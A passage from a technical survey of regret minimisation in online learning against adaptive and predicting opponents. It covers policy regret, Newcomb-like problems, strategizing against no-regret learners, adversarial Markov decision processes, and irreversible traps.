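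Neu proves that with probability at least 1 − δ, no action's total estimated loss exceeds its true total by more than ln(N/δ)/(2γ). Because this holds for all actions at once, it also holds for the one the opponent ends up favouring. If the agent tunes its parameters for 99% confidence, its regret over 10,000 rounds with ten actions is at most about 2,350, whereas the best earlier bound was about 4,280.

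Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, apply Exp3-IX to a language model that may answer "I don't know". The agent chooses a confidence threshold in each round, and the model answers only if its confidence reaches the threshold. A user then marks the answer right or wrong. The user may be hostile and may react to earlier answers, but not to the current draw. The verdict also applies to every other threshold at which the model would have given the answer. Using this extra information reduces the regret from order √(TN ln N) to order √(T ln N), the same rate as with full feedback.

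### A seller who predicts the buyer

The opponents discussed so far react to the agent's past actions. An opponent that predicts the agent's next action well enough is as dangerous as one that sees the agent's random draw before setting the payoffs.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each. The buyer may take one box or neither. The day before, the seller predicted his choice and put $3 into each box that she expected him not to buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box the buyer takes, it contains money with probability 0.25, so he loses 25 cents on average:

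0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

He should apparently walk away, but under causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes, he should buy a box. His choice cannot change what is already in the boxes, so he works from his beliefs about yesterday's prediction. Let p₀ be the probability that the seller predicted no purchase, and p₁ and p₂ the probabilities that she predicted box 1 and box 2. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box has a probability of ½ or more of containing money. Buying that box seems worth at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

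The buyer can lose money even if he foresees the mistake. Suppose the seller offers on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. A buyer who knows that he will follow causal decision theory on Tuesday expects to lose 25 cents on the sale, so he pays to cancel it. He loses 20 cents for certain, although he would have lost nothing by refusing both offers.

A seller can profit even if her predictions are only slightly better than chance. If she predicts the buyer's choice correctly 51% of the time, she can put $2.02 in the box she expects him not to take. The buyer still expects to gain at least one cent, but he loses about one cent on average.

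Minimising regret leads to strange choices here too. Suppose the seller repeats the offer every day and, for simplicity, is never wrong. The comparator is the best fixed choice given how the boxes were actually filled.

| Buyer's behaviour | Earnings per day | Comparator's earnings per day | Regret per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never buys | $0 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Alternates between the boxes | −$1 | $0.50 | $1.50 |
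| Always buys box 1 | −$1 | $2.00 | $3.00 |

The buyer who alternates loses a dollar a day but has less regret than the one who never buys. The comparator's total includes money that was in a box only because the buyer was not going to take it.

Tossing a coin helps the buyer if the seller cannot predict how it will land. He then finds the money at least half the time and gains at least 50 cents a day on average. But the seller may be able to predict that he will toss a coin, even if she cannot predict the result. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a seller who empties both boxes if she sees the buyer randomise. Buying at random then loses him a dollar, so a causal decision theorist doesn't randomise, and the seller can exploit him as before.

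How realistic such predictors are depends on the agent. Anyone who has the source code and inputs of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, point out that predicting a program that randomises also requires the exact state of its random number generator and any unpredictable inputs, such as a video stream. They think artificial agents can almost always randomise independently in practice, but object to a standard of rationality that depends on this ability.

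### When payoffs depend on the mixture

Payoffs can also depend on the mixture, so an unpredictable draw does not solve every problem. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, gives the example of self-driving cars. Careful driving may cause few delays on a single day. But once other drivers learn that these cars nearly always give way, they cut in more often, whatever a particular car does that day.

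Bell and colleagues' main example is a version of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take only a closed box, or take it and a second box that always contains a prize. A predictor is more likely to fill the closed box if the agent is more likely to take it alone. In their version, if the agent takes only the closed box with probability p, then on average taking one box earns 10p and taking both earns 5 + 10p.

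Taking both boxes is always better by 5 once p is fixed, so the agent's regret is 5p per round. Its expected payoff is

p × 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p.

A no-regret agent must therefore move p towards 0, where it earns 5 per round. An agent that always takes one box earns 10 and has a regret of 5 per round. Hedge's guarantee still holds, because this opponent sees only the mixture, but achieving low regret halves the agent's payoff. Defenders of causal decision theory accept this result because they think taking both boxes is rational. But low regret is the wrong goal here if we judge an agent by what it earns.

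Bell and colleagues show that a common class of reinforcement learning agents has the same tendency. These agents estimate the value of each action and, in the long run, choose the action with the highest estimate. If their behaviour converges, it converges to a *ratifiable* mixture, in which every action the agent takes is a best action given that mixture. In a one-state problem like this one, a ratifiable mixture is one with zero pseudo-regret. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable mixture is to take both boxes every time.

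Zero regret can also be compatible with very different payoffs. Suppose an agent plays against a copy of itself that uses the same mixture. Each earns 2 if both choose action a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a with probability ⅓ are all ratifiable, but they earn 2, 1 and ⅔ on average, respectively.

The agent's policy may also fail to converge. In another of Bell and colleagues' examples, Death predicts how likely the agent is to be in each of two cities and goes to each with that probability. The agent does best by choosing each city half the time. An agent that always favours the city it currently estimates to be better, apart from occasional exploration, never mixes evenly, so its policy cannot converge.

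An agent that reasons about a set of possible environments instead of a single prior can do better. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an experiment with such an agent in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor makes mistakes. Taking one box is the better choice once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 55%, and the agent chose the better policy both above and below that threshold.

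### Judging agents by payoffs they received

Oesterheld and colleagues propose dropping hypothetical payoffs. They start from a simpler offer in which option A always pays ½, and option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 if it chooses B.

An agent that cannot randomise independently cannot be no-regret here. If it chooses A in a share x of the rounds, it earns x/2 per round. Always choosing A would have earned ½, and always choosing B would appear to have earned x. Regret per round is therefore the larger of ½ and x, minus x/2. It reaches its minimum of ¼ at x = ½, where the agent also earns ¼. Always choosing A would double the agent's earnings to ½ but also raise its regret to ½.

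Under their alternative, the agent considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an action and promises a payoff.

1. The hypotheses bid for control in each round, and none can bid more than its current wealth.
2. The agent follows the highest bidder.
3. That hypothesis pays its bid and receives the payoff that the agent actually earned.

A hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. A small allowance lets every hypothesis return for further tests, but the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero. In the offer above, one hypothesis can promise ½ for choosing A and always keep its promise, so the agent learns to choose A nearly all the time. The agent also learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

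This standard avoids the false comparisons in the table of boxes, but its guarantee holds only in the long run, with no bound like √T for a game of fixed length. It also allows two agents that meet it to settle on almost any outcome that gives each more than the best payoff it could secure with a single fixed action.

### Opponents who cannot aim precisely

Limiting the opponent's precision can also make learning easier. Suppose the agent has to label a number between 0 and 1 as yes or no in each round. Its regret is measured against the best threshold rule, which labels every number above some cut-off as yes.

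A worst-case opponent presents the midpoint of an interval and labels it by a fair coin flip. It then keeps the half of the interval where a threshold would agree with all labels so far, and repeats. The agent is wrong half the time on average, but some threshold fits every label, so expected regret over T rounds is T/2. The opponent achieves this without ever seeing the agent's draw. It can continue for any number of rounds because threshold rules have infinite Littlestone dimension.

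The opponent has to aim at ever smaller intervals, which are less than a millionth wide after 20 rounds. *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2020) adds slight random noise to the opponent's choices, so that it cannot aim so precisely. Under a standard definition, given in *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022), an opponent is *σ-smooth* if it draws each number from a distribution whose density is at most 1/σ times the uniform density. With σ = 0.01, the opponent can concentrate on any hundredth of the range, but it has at most a 1% chance of hitting a given interval one ten-thousandth wide.

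Hedge can now compete with all thresholds by using a fine grid of them as experts. For 10,000 rounds and σ = 0.01, the grid can have a million evenly spaced thresholds. Any other threshold disagrees with the nearest one on the grid only about numbers that fall between the two. The opponent hits a given gap in the grid with probability at most 1/10,000 per round, so on average at most once over the game, and even the fullest gap is very unlikely to receive more than ten numbers. Hedge's regret bound with a million experts is about 263, so the agent's expected regret against the best threshold is at most about 275, compared with 5,000 in the worst case.

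The opponent may still adapt to everything the agent has done. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) shows that regret against adaptive smooth opponents is nearly the same as in ordinary statistical learning, where the data come from a fixed distribution. The bound depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of objects that the rules in a class can label in every possible way. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) states the bound as √(T × VC dimension × log(T/σ)). Even a little smoothing helps a lot, because σ appears only inside the logarithm. For thresholds, which have VC dimension 1, and T = 10,000, reducing σ from 0.01 to one in a million raises the bound only from about 372 to 480.

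Smoothness limits which numbers the opponent can present, but not how it labels them. If the opponent sees the agent's answer before choosing the label, it can make every answer wrong. One of the two fixed strategies, always saying yes or always saying no, would then have been right at least half the time, so the agent's regret is again at least T/2.

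## Opponents that respond to the agent's earlier actions

Hedge's guarantee still holds when the opponent reacts to the agent's earlier actions, but low regret then means less. Regret compares the agent's payoff with what the best fixed action would have earned against the opponent's actual moves, but the opponent might have moved differently if the agent had played that action throughout.

### Tit-for-tat

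In each round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agent and the opponent each choose to cooperate or defect. The table gives the agent's payoffs, which again extend beyond the range from 0 to 1.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat. It cooperates in round 1 and then copies whatever the agent did in the round before.

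Over 100 rounds, an agent that always defects earns 5 once and 1 in each of the other 99 rounds, for a total of 104. The opponent cooperates once and defects 99 times. Constant cooperation would have earned 3 against those same moves, so the agent has no regret. An agent that always cooperates earns 300 but has a regret of 200, because the opponent cooperates 100 times and constant defection would have earned 500 against those moves.

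Any no-regret agent ends up defecting here in all but a vanishing share of rounds. Defecting earns at least 1 more than cooperating whatever the opponent does in that round, so every cooperation adds at least 1 to the agent's regret relative to constant defection. The agent then earns about 1 per round, where it could have earned 3.

### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a measure that takes the opponent's reactions into account. Let gₜ(a(1), …, a(t)) be the payoff in round t if the agent has played the actions a(1) to a(t). The agent's policy regret is

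[max over i of Σ gₜ(i, …, i)] − E[Σ gₜ(a(1), …, a(t))].

The comparator's payoffs are those the opponent would have set if the agent had played i from the start. Ordinary regret instead uses gₜ(a(1), …, a(t−1), i), which assumes the opponent would still have reacted to the actions the agent actually played. The two measures agree if the opponent is oblivious.

In the tit-for-tat example, constant defection has a policy regret of 300 − 104 = 196 and constant cooperation has none. The comparator is still a fixed action, so an agent that changes its action can beat it. For example, cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last earns 302 rather than 300.

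Arora, Dekel and Tewari point out that an agent can lower its ordinary regret either by earning more or by making its comparator earn less. Suppose the opponent responds to one action by setting every payoff to 0 in the next round. An agent that keeps playing this action earns nothing after the first round, yet it has almost no regret because every alternative also has a payoff of 0 in those rounds.

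### An opponent with unlimited memory

No agent can guarantee low policy regret against an opponent that remembers the whole game. The proof needs only the agent's first action.

1. The opponent works out which action the agent is most likely to draw in round 1. With N actions, the probability p of that draw is at least 1/N.
2. If the agent draws it, every action pays 0 from round 2 onwards. If the agent draws anything else, every action pays 1.
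3. Any other fixed action would have earned 1 in each of those rounds, so the agent's policy regret is p(T − 1).

With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, that is at least 1,000 points. The agent's ordinary regret is 0, because all actions give the same payoff in any given round. Nothing the agent does after the first draw can restore the lost payoff.

The opponent can also harm a particular algorithm without punishing it permanently. Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe an opponent that simulates Exp3 and sets the loss of each action equal to the probability that Exp3 gives it. Exp3 drifts towards choosing all actions equally often, and with ten actions it then loses 0.1 per round. If the agent had always chosen the same action, its loss per round would have fallen towards zero, because the simulated Exp3 keeps lowering the probability of an action that incurs losses.

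### Playing in blocks

The agent can achieve low policy regret if the opponent has limited memory. An opponent has memory m if the agent's payoff depends only on its current action and its previous m actions, so tit-for-tat has memory 1. Arora, Dekel and Tewari show how to convert an ordinary bandit algorithm such as Exp3 into one with low policy regret against these opponents.

1. The agent divides the game into blocks of τ rounds, where τ is larger than m.
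2. At the start of each block, Exp3 draws an action, and the agent plays it for the whole block.
3. At the end, the agent gives Exp3 the average payoff of the block, as if it came from a single round.

The next table shows the average payoffs against tit-for-tat in blocks of ten rounds.

| Agent's action in the previous block | Cooperate for ten rounds | Defect for ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 3.0 | 1.4 |
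| Defected | 2.7 | 1.0 |

Cooperation now has the higher average in both rows, so Exp3 learns to cooperate. Even blocks of three rounds would be long enough.

For payoffs between 0 and 1, let R(J) be the algorithm's bound on ordinary regret over J rounds. The policy regret of the block version is then at most

τR(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

The first term arises because the algorithm makes only T/τ decisions and each one counts for τ rounds. The second covers the first m rounds of each block, when the opponent may still be reacting to the previous block's action. The last covers an unfinished block at the end of the game.

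If R(J) is C√J, the first term equals C√(τT). Longer blocks raise this term, because the agent learns from fewer decisions, but lower the second. With τ = T^(1/3), both terms are of order T^(2/3), and a block length of any other order would make one of them larger. For ten actions and a million rounds, the Exp3 bound used in the paper puts ordinary regret below about 12,700. Against an opponent with memory 1, the recommended blocks of about 18 rounds put policy regret below about 109,000, or 0.11 per round.

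The agent does not need to know m, but without that knowledge the bound grows in proportion to m + 1. If the agent knows m, it can omit the first m rounds of each block from the average and choose the block length based on m. The bound then grows only with the cube root of m.

The 2012 paper left open whether a better method could bring regret back to √T. Feng and Loh (2018), in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*, proved that none can, even with full feedback and an opponent with memory 1. Their opponent bases each round's loss on the agent's previous action and adds 1 if the agent has just switched actions. Full feedback shows the agent the loss for every current action, but not the losses that would have followed a different previous action. To learn about another action, the agent must therefore switch to it and incur the extra loss.

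The explicit lower bound is T^(2/3)/(500 log₂ T), or about one point over a million rounds. It establishes how policy regret grows with T, but gives little information about how large that regret is in a game of realistic length.

### Opponents that force a choice between the two

No agent can keep both kinds of regret low against tit-for-tat. An agent with low ordinary regret defects in nearly every round, and its policy regret is about 2 per round. An agent with low policy regret must earn nearly 3 per round, which requires cooperating in nearly every round, since alternating between the two actions earns only 2.5. Its ordinary regret is then about 2 per round.

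*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) states this conflict as a theorem. Tit-for-tat proves the theorem, but the example sketched in the paper does not. In that example, if the agent's last two actions were the same, it earns ½ for repeating the action and 1 for changing it. If they differed, it earns 0. Constant play earns ½ per round and has high ordinary regret, as the paper says. The example fails because an agent that plays A, A, B, B, A, A and so on also earns ½ per round on average, and its ordinary regret is negative.

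The same paper shows that the conflict disappears if both players use stable no-regret algorithms. An algorithm is stable if changing the other player's last few actions hardly alters the probabilities it assigns to its own actions. Hedge and Exp3 are stable because they learn slowly in long games, so an opponent using either would barely react to a brief change in the agent's play.

This result depends on a narrower definition of policy regret, in which the comparator replaces only the agent's last m actions and m is small compared with √T. In the earlier game, matching on a earns each player 2, matching on b earns 1 and a mismatch earns nothing. If both players run Hedge with initial weights that strongly favour b, they settle on b and earn 1 per round. Playing a for only a few rounds would have gained the agent nothing, but if it had played a from the start, the opponent would have learned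 to do the same and the agent would have earned nearly 2 per round. Stability therefore does not guarantee low policy regret when the comparator replaces the agent's whole history.

### How an opponent exploits a no-regret agent

An opponent with its own payoffs can plan its actions based on how the agent learns. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, compare what such an opponent earns with the *Stackelberg value*, the most it could earn per round if it announced a mixed strategy in advance and the agent chose its best response.

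The opponent can get almost this much from any no-regret agent, provided none of the agent's actions is weakly dominated. The opponent plays the same mixture in every round, adjusted slightly so that the response it wants is the agent's only best response. Any other response then gives the agent a lower expected payoff, so the share of rounds in which a no-regret agent chooses one must shrink towards zero.

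The opponent can't get more than this if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same number, or if the agent has only two actions. If the agent has three actions, the opponent can sometimes get more. The game below is from Deng and colleagues, with 0.1 in place of a quantity that shrinks as the game gets longer. Each cell gives the opponent's payoff, then the agent's.

| Opponent's action | Agent plays Left | Agent plays Mid | Agent plays Right |
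|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 and 0.1 | −2 and −1 | −2 and 0 |
| Bottom | 0 and −1 | −2 and 1 | 2 and 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The opponent can gain only if the agent plays Right, but once the opponent plays Bottom more than half the time, the agent's best response is Mid. If the opponent plays Bottom exactly half the time and the agent plays Right, the opponent's average payoff is 0.

Suppose the opponent now plays Top for 5,000 rounds and then Bottom for 5,000. After the first half, Left would have earned the agent 500 points, Right 0 and Mid −5,000. Left then loses a point per round and falls behind Right after 500 rounds. Mid is the best response to Bottom, but its total takes the whole second half to recover from −5,000. Hedge therefore plays Right for most of the second half, and the opponent earns 2 points each time.

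If Hedge uses its best learning rate for this game, about 0.015, the opponent earns about 7,850 points in total, compared with 0 from the best announced mixture. The agent's expected regret is only about 30, because it ends the game with about −30 points and no fixed action would have earned more than 0.

The plan works in long games against every *mean-based* algorithm, meaning one that almost never chooses an action whose past total is clearly behind. Hedge, Exp3 and follow-the-perturbed-leader are all mean-based. An opponent who tracks the totals can predict which action such an agent will choose, and can influence that choice by changing the totals. Deng and colleagues frame finding the best plan as a control problem but do not solve it. As its title indicates, *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) concerns how hard such plans can be to compute.

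### Swap regret

No single action would have served the agent better in this game, but it would have gained a lot by playing Mid whenever it played Right. *Swap regret* counts such improvements:

swap regret = max over π of Σ [g(π(a(t)), t) − g(a(t), t)],

where π is a rule that replaces each action with another or leaves it alone. Ordinary regret allows only rules that replace every action with the same one. In the example, Hedge's swap regret is about 4,000, nearly all of it from replacing Right with Mid.

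Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2005 how to turn any no-regret algorithm into one whose swap regret per round also goes to zero. Against such an agent, the opponent's average payoff cannot stay above the Stackelberg value. This is because, over the rounds in which the agent took a particular action, that action must be nearly the best response to the opponent's average behaviour in those rounds, or the agent would have gained by swapping it for another. The opponent could therefore have earned about as much in those rounds by announcing its average behaviour as a mixture, which by definition earns at most the Stackelberg value.

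With two actions, swapping both at once gains the sum of the agent's regrets against the two fixed actions. Low ordinary regret therefore implies low swap regret, which is why the opponent needed a third action.

Swap regret does not protect an agent if the Stackelberg outcome is bad for that agent. This measure also holds payoffs fixed, so an agent with low swap regret still defects against tit-for-tat. Arora, Dekel and Tewari define a version of it that includes the opponent's reactions, and their block method works for that version too.

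### An agent with private information

An agent that keeps its regret low can also reveal private information that it would do better to hide. In *Robust Online Learning with Private Information*, Okumura (2025) studies a buyer, such as an advertiser bidding for space on a website, who values each purchase at a fixed amount that the seller does not know. In every round, the seller sets what each bid wins and costs, and the buyer can always opt out. The environment may be stationary, with terms drawn from a fixed distribution, or adaptive, with a seller who knows the buyer's algorithm and adjusts the terms to maximise revenue.

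Okumura calls an algorithm unsafe if, in a long enough game, the seller can take almost all of the buyer's value in every case, without knowing that value at the start. He proves that every algorithm with no external regret (his term for ordinary regret) is unsafe.

Suppose a buyer values an item at either 0.3 or 0.4. The seller first charges 0.35. A buyer with the higher value gains 0.05 from each purchase, and one with the lower value loses 0.05. A no-regret buyer must therefore soon buy most of the time if its value is 0.4 and refuse most of the time if its value is 0.3. Once the seller has learned the value from this behaviour, it charges slightly less than that value for the rest of the game. Refusing would cause regret, so the buyer keeps buying, even though it gains almost nothing from each purchase.

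The theorem covers any no-regret algorithm, but the game may have to be very long. With two actions and Exp3's regret bound, the test in the proof takes about 666,000 rounds of a million-round game to identify the buyer's value with 90% probability. In a game of 100 million rounds, it takes about 6.7 million. The proof allows for a buyer that reveals its value as slowly as the bound permits, so most buyers would probably reveal theirs sooner.

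Low swap regret does not help, because it implies low ordinary regret. This is consistent with the limit that Deng and colleagues proved, because a seller who knows the buyer's value has a Stackelberg value almost equal to it.

Some algorithms that guarantee low regret only in stationary environments are also unsafe. One of them tries every action for a while and then commits permanently to the one that did best. A seller facing this algorithm can offer good terms until it commits and then raise the price.

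The remedy, Explore-Exploit-Punish, adds a check on the seller.

1. The buyer tries each action equally often and records what it wins and costs, with a margin of error.
2. It then plays the action that did best and keeps checking the terms.
3. If the price becomes clearly higher than before, or the buyer clearly wins less often, it opts out for the rest of the game.

The seller can then earn little more than it would by keeping the best fixed price. If the two values are equally likely, that price is 0.3, because charging 0.4 would halve its sales. A buyer with a value of 0.4 therefore gains 0.1 per round. The algorithm's regret per round still goes to zero in a stationary environment.

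In return, the buyer gives up the guarantee against arbitrary payoffs. If prices rise for an innocent reason, such as the arrival of another bidder, the buyer opts out permanently, even when the slots are still worth buying. The seller's fixed price may also exclude buyers with low values. Okumura offers a variant in which the buyer uses its actions as a code to tell the seller its value, but this prevents the lost sales only if the seller understands the code. The safety standard is also modest, since a buyer who never buys anything meets it.

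### Policy regret in Markov games

In many settings, both sides' actions also change the situation they face next. A *Markov game* models these situations as states. Each episode has H steps, and at each step the players' actions determine the payoffs and the probabilities of the next state. The agent now chooses a policy, which specifies an action for every state and step, and the opponent reacts to the agent's policies so far, including the current one.

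Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, examine which opponents allow low policy regret over T episodes.

| Restrictions on the opponent | What the agent faces |
|---|---|
| None | Policy regret can grow in proportion to T |
| Limited memory | The number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with H |
| Limited memory and a fixed rule for reacting | Policy regret can grow in proportion to T until T reaches the number of policies |
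| As above, with similar reactions to similar policies | Policy regret of order √T is achievable |

The third row is hardly better than the first in practice. With ten states, two actions and five steps, there are 2⁵⁰ policies, or about 10¹⁵. An opponent might react favourably to just one of them, and the agent would have to find it by trial and error. If similar policies draw similar reactions, the agent also learns something from each attempt about the policies it has not tried.

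The √T rate is consistent with Feng and Loh's lower bound because their opponent may change the payoffs arbitrarily from round to round. Once an opponent with a fixed rule has adjusted to a policy, that policy's expected payoff is constant, so the agent can estimate it by playing the policy repeatedly. If the opponent always responds in its own best interest, the comparator earns the Stackelberg value with the agent as the leader. Low policy regret then gives the agent the advantage that the opponent had in the game with Left, Mid and Right.

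*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the √T rate to games in which the agent sees only signals of the state. The algorithm keeps a set of models of the game and of the opponent's reactions that fit the data so far. It plays the best policy for the most favourable model in the set over a long stretch of episodes, stopping early if the model no longer fits the data. The maximum length doubles from one stretch to the next, so the agent changes policy rarely, and the regret due to the opponent's memory grows only with log T. With blocks of equal length, as in the 2012 method, that regret grows with the number of blocks.

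Arora also proves that √T is unavoidable, even against an opponent without memory, and extends the upper bound to opponents whose memory is unlimited but fades at a constant rate. The agent still depends on the opponent reacting smoothly. An opponent who stops cooperating entirely once the agent's probability of defecting passes some threshold breaks this assumption, because an arbitrarily small change in the agent's policy can completely change the opponent's reaction.

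## Lasting consequences and irreversible mistakes

An action can have lasting effects even if no opponent reacts to it. A robot that drops its only tool has to work without it from then on. States can represent such effects, as in a Markov game. If the rules for moving between states stay the same and the agent can recover from its mistakes, it can still keep its regret to order √T. It can lose this guarantee if the opponent controls the rules, or if a single mistake is permanent.

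### Regret in a Markov decision process

A *Markov decision process* is a Markov game without a second player. The agent's action alone therefore determines its payoff and the transition probabilities, which are the probabilities of each possible next state.

In the online version, the agent plays T episodes of H steps, always from the same starting state. In the setting that Jin, Rouyer and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, study, the opponent knows the agent's algorithm and sets the payoffs of all episodes in advance. Let Vₜ(π) be the expected total payoff of policy π in episode t, and πₜ the policy that the agent used. Regret is then

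R(T) = [max over π of Σ Vₜ(π)] − Σ Vₜ(πₜ).

The comparator visits the states its own actions lead to, which may differ from those the agent visited. This measure therefore includes the later effects of an action, as policy regret does, but only until the episode ends.

### Fixed transitions

The agent could run Hedge with every policy as an expert, but the earlier example with ten states, two actions and five steps would require 2⁵⁰ weights. To avoid this, the agent can describe a policy by its *occupancy measure*, which lists the probability, for every step, state and action, that the policy reaches that state at that step and takes that action. This list has only 100 entries in the example.

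A policy can be described by a list of how often, on average, it visits each state and takes each action there. Its expected payoff is the sum of each entry times the corresponding payoff, so it is linear in the list. When transitions are fixed, the possible lists form a convex set. *Online Convex Optimization in Adversarial Markov Decision Processes* (2019) explains that this makes the problem one of online convex optimisation, so the agent can use methods such as follow-the-regularised-leader.

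Eyal Even-Dar, Sham Kakade and Yishay Mansour introduced the problem in a 2004 conference paper, followed by a 2009 journal article. They made stricter assumptions, under which the agent knows the transition probabilities, sees the reward every action would have given in every state, and acts continuously, without episodes. In each state, the agent runs an experts algorithm that scores actions by their immediate reward and their effect on later rewards. Its regret is at most of order √(T ln A) times the square of the mixing time, where A is the number of actions and the mixing time is roughly how long the starting state continues to matter. The bound therefore becomes a hundred times larger if the effects of a mistake last ten times as long.

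Later researchers removed most of these assumptions. According to Jin and colleagues, an agent that doesn't know the transitions and sees only the payoffs it receives can keep regret to order HS√(AT), ignoring logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states. Counting the ten states separately at each of five steps gives S = 50. Without constants and logarithms, the bound over a million episodes is then about 354,000, or 0.35 per episode, compared with a maximum payoff of 5 per episode.

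### When the opponent also sets the transitions

The position is much worse for the agent if the opponent can change the transitions from one episode to the next.

| Who controls the transitions | What the agent observes | Regret over T episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, they are fixed | The states it visits and the payoffs it receives | Order √T is achievable |
| The opponent | All payoffs and transitions after each episode | Order √T is achievable, but hard to compute |
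| The opponent | The states it visits and the payoffs it receives | Can grow in proportion to T until T is exponential in H |
| The opponent, at a few known steps | The states it visits and the payoffs it receives | Order √T is achievable, with a factor exponential in the number of those steps |

With full information, the agent can calculate what each policy would have earned in each episode. Hedge's guarantee still holds because it doesn't depend on where the payoffs come from. In the example with 2⁵⁰ policies, it keeps expected regret over 10,000 episodes below about 2,080, out of a possible 50,000 points. The obstacle is storing and updating a weight for every policy. No known method avoids this in general, and Jin and colleagues cite a 2013 proof that low regret is computationally hard to achieve in this setting. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen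 Transition Probability Distributions* (2013) gives a √T regret bound for one long game without episodes, again assuming full information and a process that mixes quickly.

If the agent sees only what happens to it, the opponent can also hide the information it needs. Suppose there are two actions at each step, and exactly one sequence of H actions gives the agent a better chance of a payoff at the end. Each step has two states, one for an agent that has followed this sequence so far and one for an agent that has not, and the opponent swaps their labels at random in every episode. The agent then can't use the labels to work out which state it is in, so it learns about a sequence only by playing it to the end. It effectively faces a bandit problem with 2^H actions, one for each sequence.

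Jin and colleagues cite a lower bound on regret of order min{T, √(2^H T)}, as expected for a bandit with 2^H arms. With 20 steps there are about a million action sequences, so, up to a constant factor, regret can grow in proportion to T for the first million episodes.

The agent can do better against an opponent with less control. Let C be the total distance between the actual transitions and a fixed set of transitions, summed over all steps of all T episodes. Jin and colleagues achieve regret of order √T + C, even if the agent does not know C. This bound works well if the opponent rarely interferes. But if the opponent fully controls even one step in every episode, C can reach 2T and the bound is useless.

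Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, address this case, which might arise in a network with one vulnerable router. Occupancy measures fail here because a fixed policy may reach a given state often in one episode and rarely in the next. Their solution is to add to each entry a record of what happened at the steps the opponent controls. The probability of an entry then has two factors:

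- the probability that the agent produces this entry if the opponent's steps turn out as recorded, which is the same in every episode
- the probability that the opponent's steps turn out that way, which can change from one episode to the next

The agent optimises the first factor and treats the second as part of the unknown payoff. The list now needs entries for every possible record, so it grows exponentially with the number of controlled steps. With ten states, two actions, 20 steps and one controlled step, the bound is about 400√T, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the opponent controls every transition, it rises to about 10¹³√T. Both figures assume that the comparator can remember the whole episode, which can help it because earlier events may reveal which transitions the opponent has chosen. The agent has to know which steps are vulnerable. Otherwise, the method of Schlisselberg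 and colleagues achieves only order T^(2/3).

### Traps

In all these settings, one mistake can do only limited damage. A bad choice in an episode can lose the agent at most H points, and in a process that mixes quickly, the effects of a bad choice soon fade. AI safety researchers call a setting low-stakes if a small number of decisions cannot do serious harm. Without such limits, the agent may enter a *trap*, which *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines as a state that forces regret to grow in proportion to T.

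Kosoy's example has two possible worlds. In the first, action a pays 1 and leaves everything as it was, while action b leads to a state in which every action pays 0 forever. In the second, a and b are swapped. Suppose the action that leads to this state also pays 0 itself, and the agent, not knowing which world it is in, takes b in round 1 with probability p. Its expected regret over T rounds is at least pT in the first world and at least (1 − p)T in the second. These add up to T, so its expected regret is at least T/2 in one of the worlds.

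The impossibility proof for policy regret had the same structure, but it needed an opponent that never forgets. Here the world follows simple, fixed rules, and the agent knows that only two sets of rules are possible. But the only experiment that would tell them apart risks an irreversible mistake.

Some definitions of regret avoid the problem by comparing actions only in the states that the agent reached. Once the agent is in the trap, every action gives a reward of 0, so it has no further regret. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for low regret in this sense eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring at random. Suppose an agent stays in a state with ten actions, one of which leads to a trap, and picks an action at random in 1% of rounds. Its chance of avoiding the trap for 10,000 rounds is at most about 1 in 22,000.

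An agent can safely explore like this in a simulation, but not while controlling a spacecraft or performing surgery. A simulation may also leave out details that matter. Kosoy concludes that the agent needs prior knowledge. Several models show what kind of knowledge is enough.

### A bandit with catastrophic actions

A model from 2016, based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's, does without states and makes the worst payoffs enormous. In each round, the opponent gives every action an ordinary payoff R between 0 and 1 and a risk of catastrophe C. The action's net payoff is

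M = R − C/τ,

where τ is the tolerance for risk and might be as small as 10⁻²⁰. A certain catastrophe then costs 10²⁰ points. Exp3's regret bound grows with the range of payoffs, so it is useless here.

The agent can give up its payoff in a round to learn about the action it has drawn. In an exploration step, it learns the action's R and C but earns nothing and suffers no catastrophe. In a deployment step, it receives the net payoff but observes nothing.

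1. It replaces the net payoff with a surrogate, R − min(C/τ, z), which limits the penalty for risk to z points.
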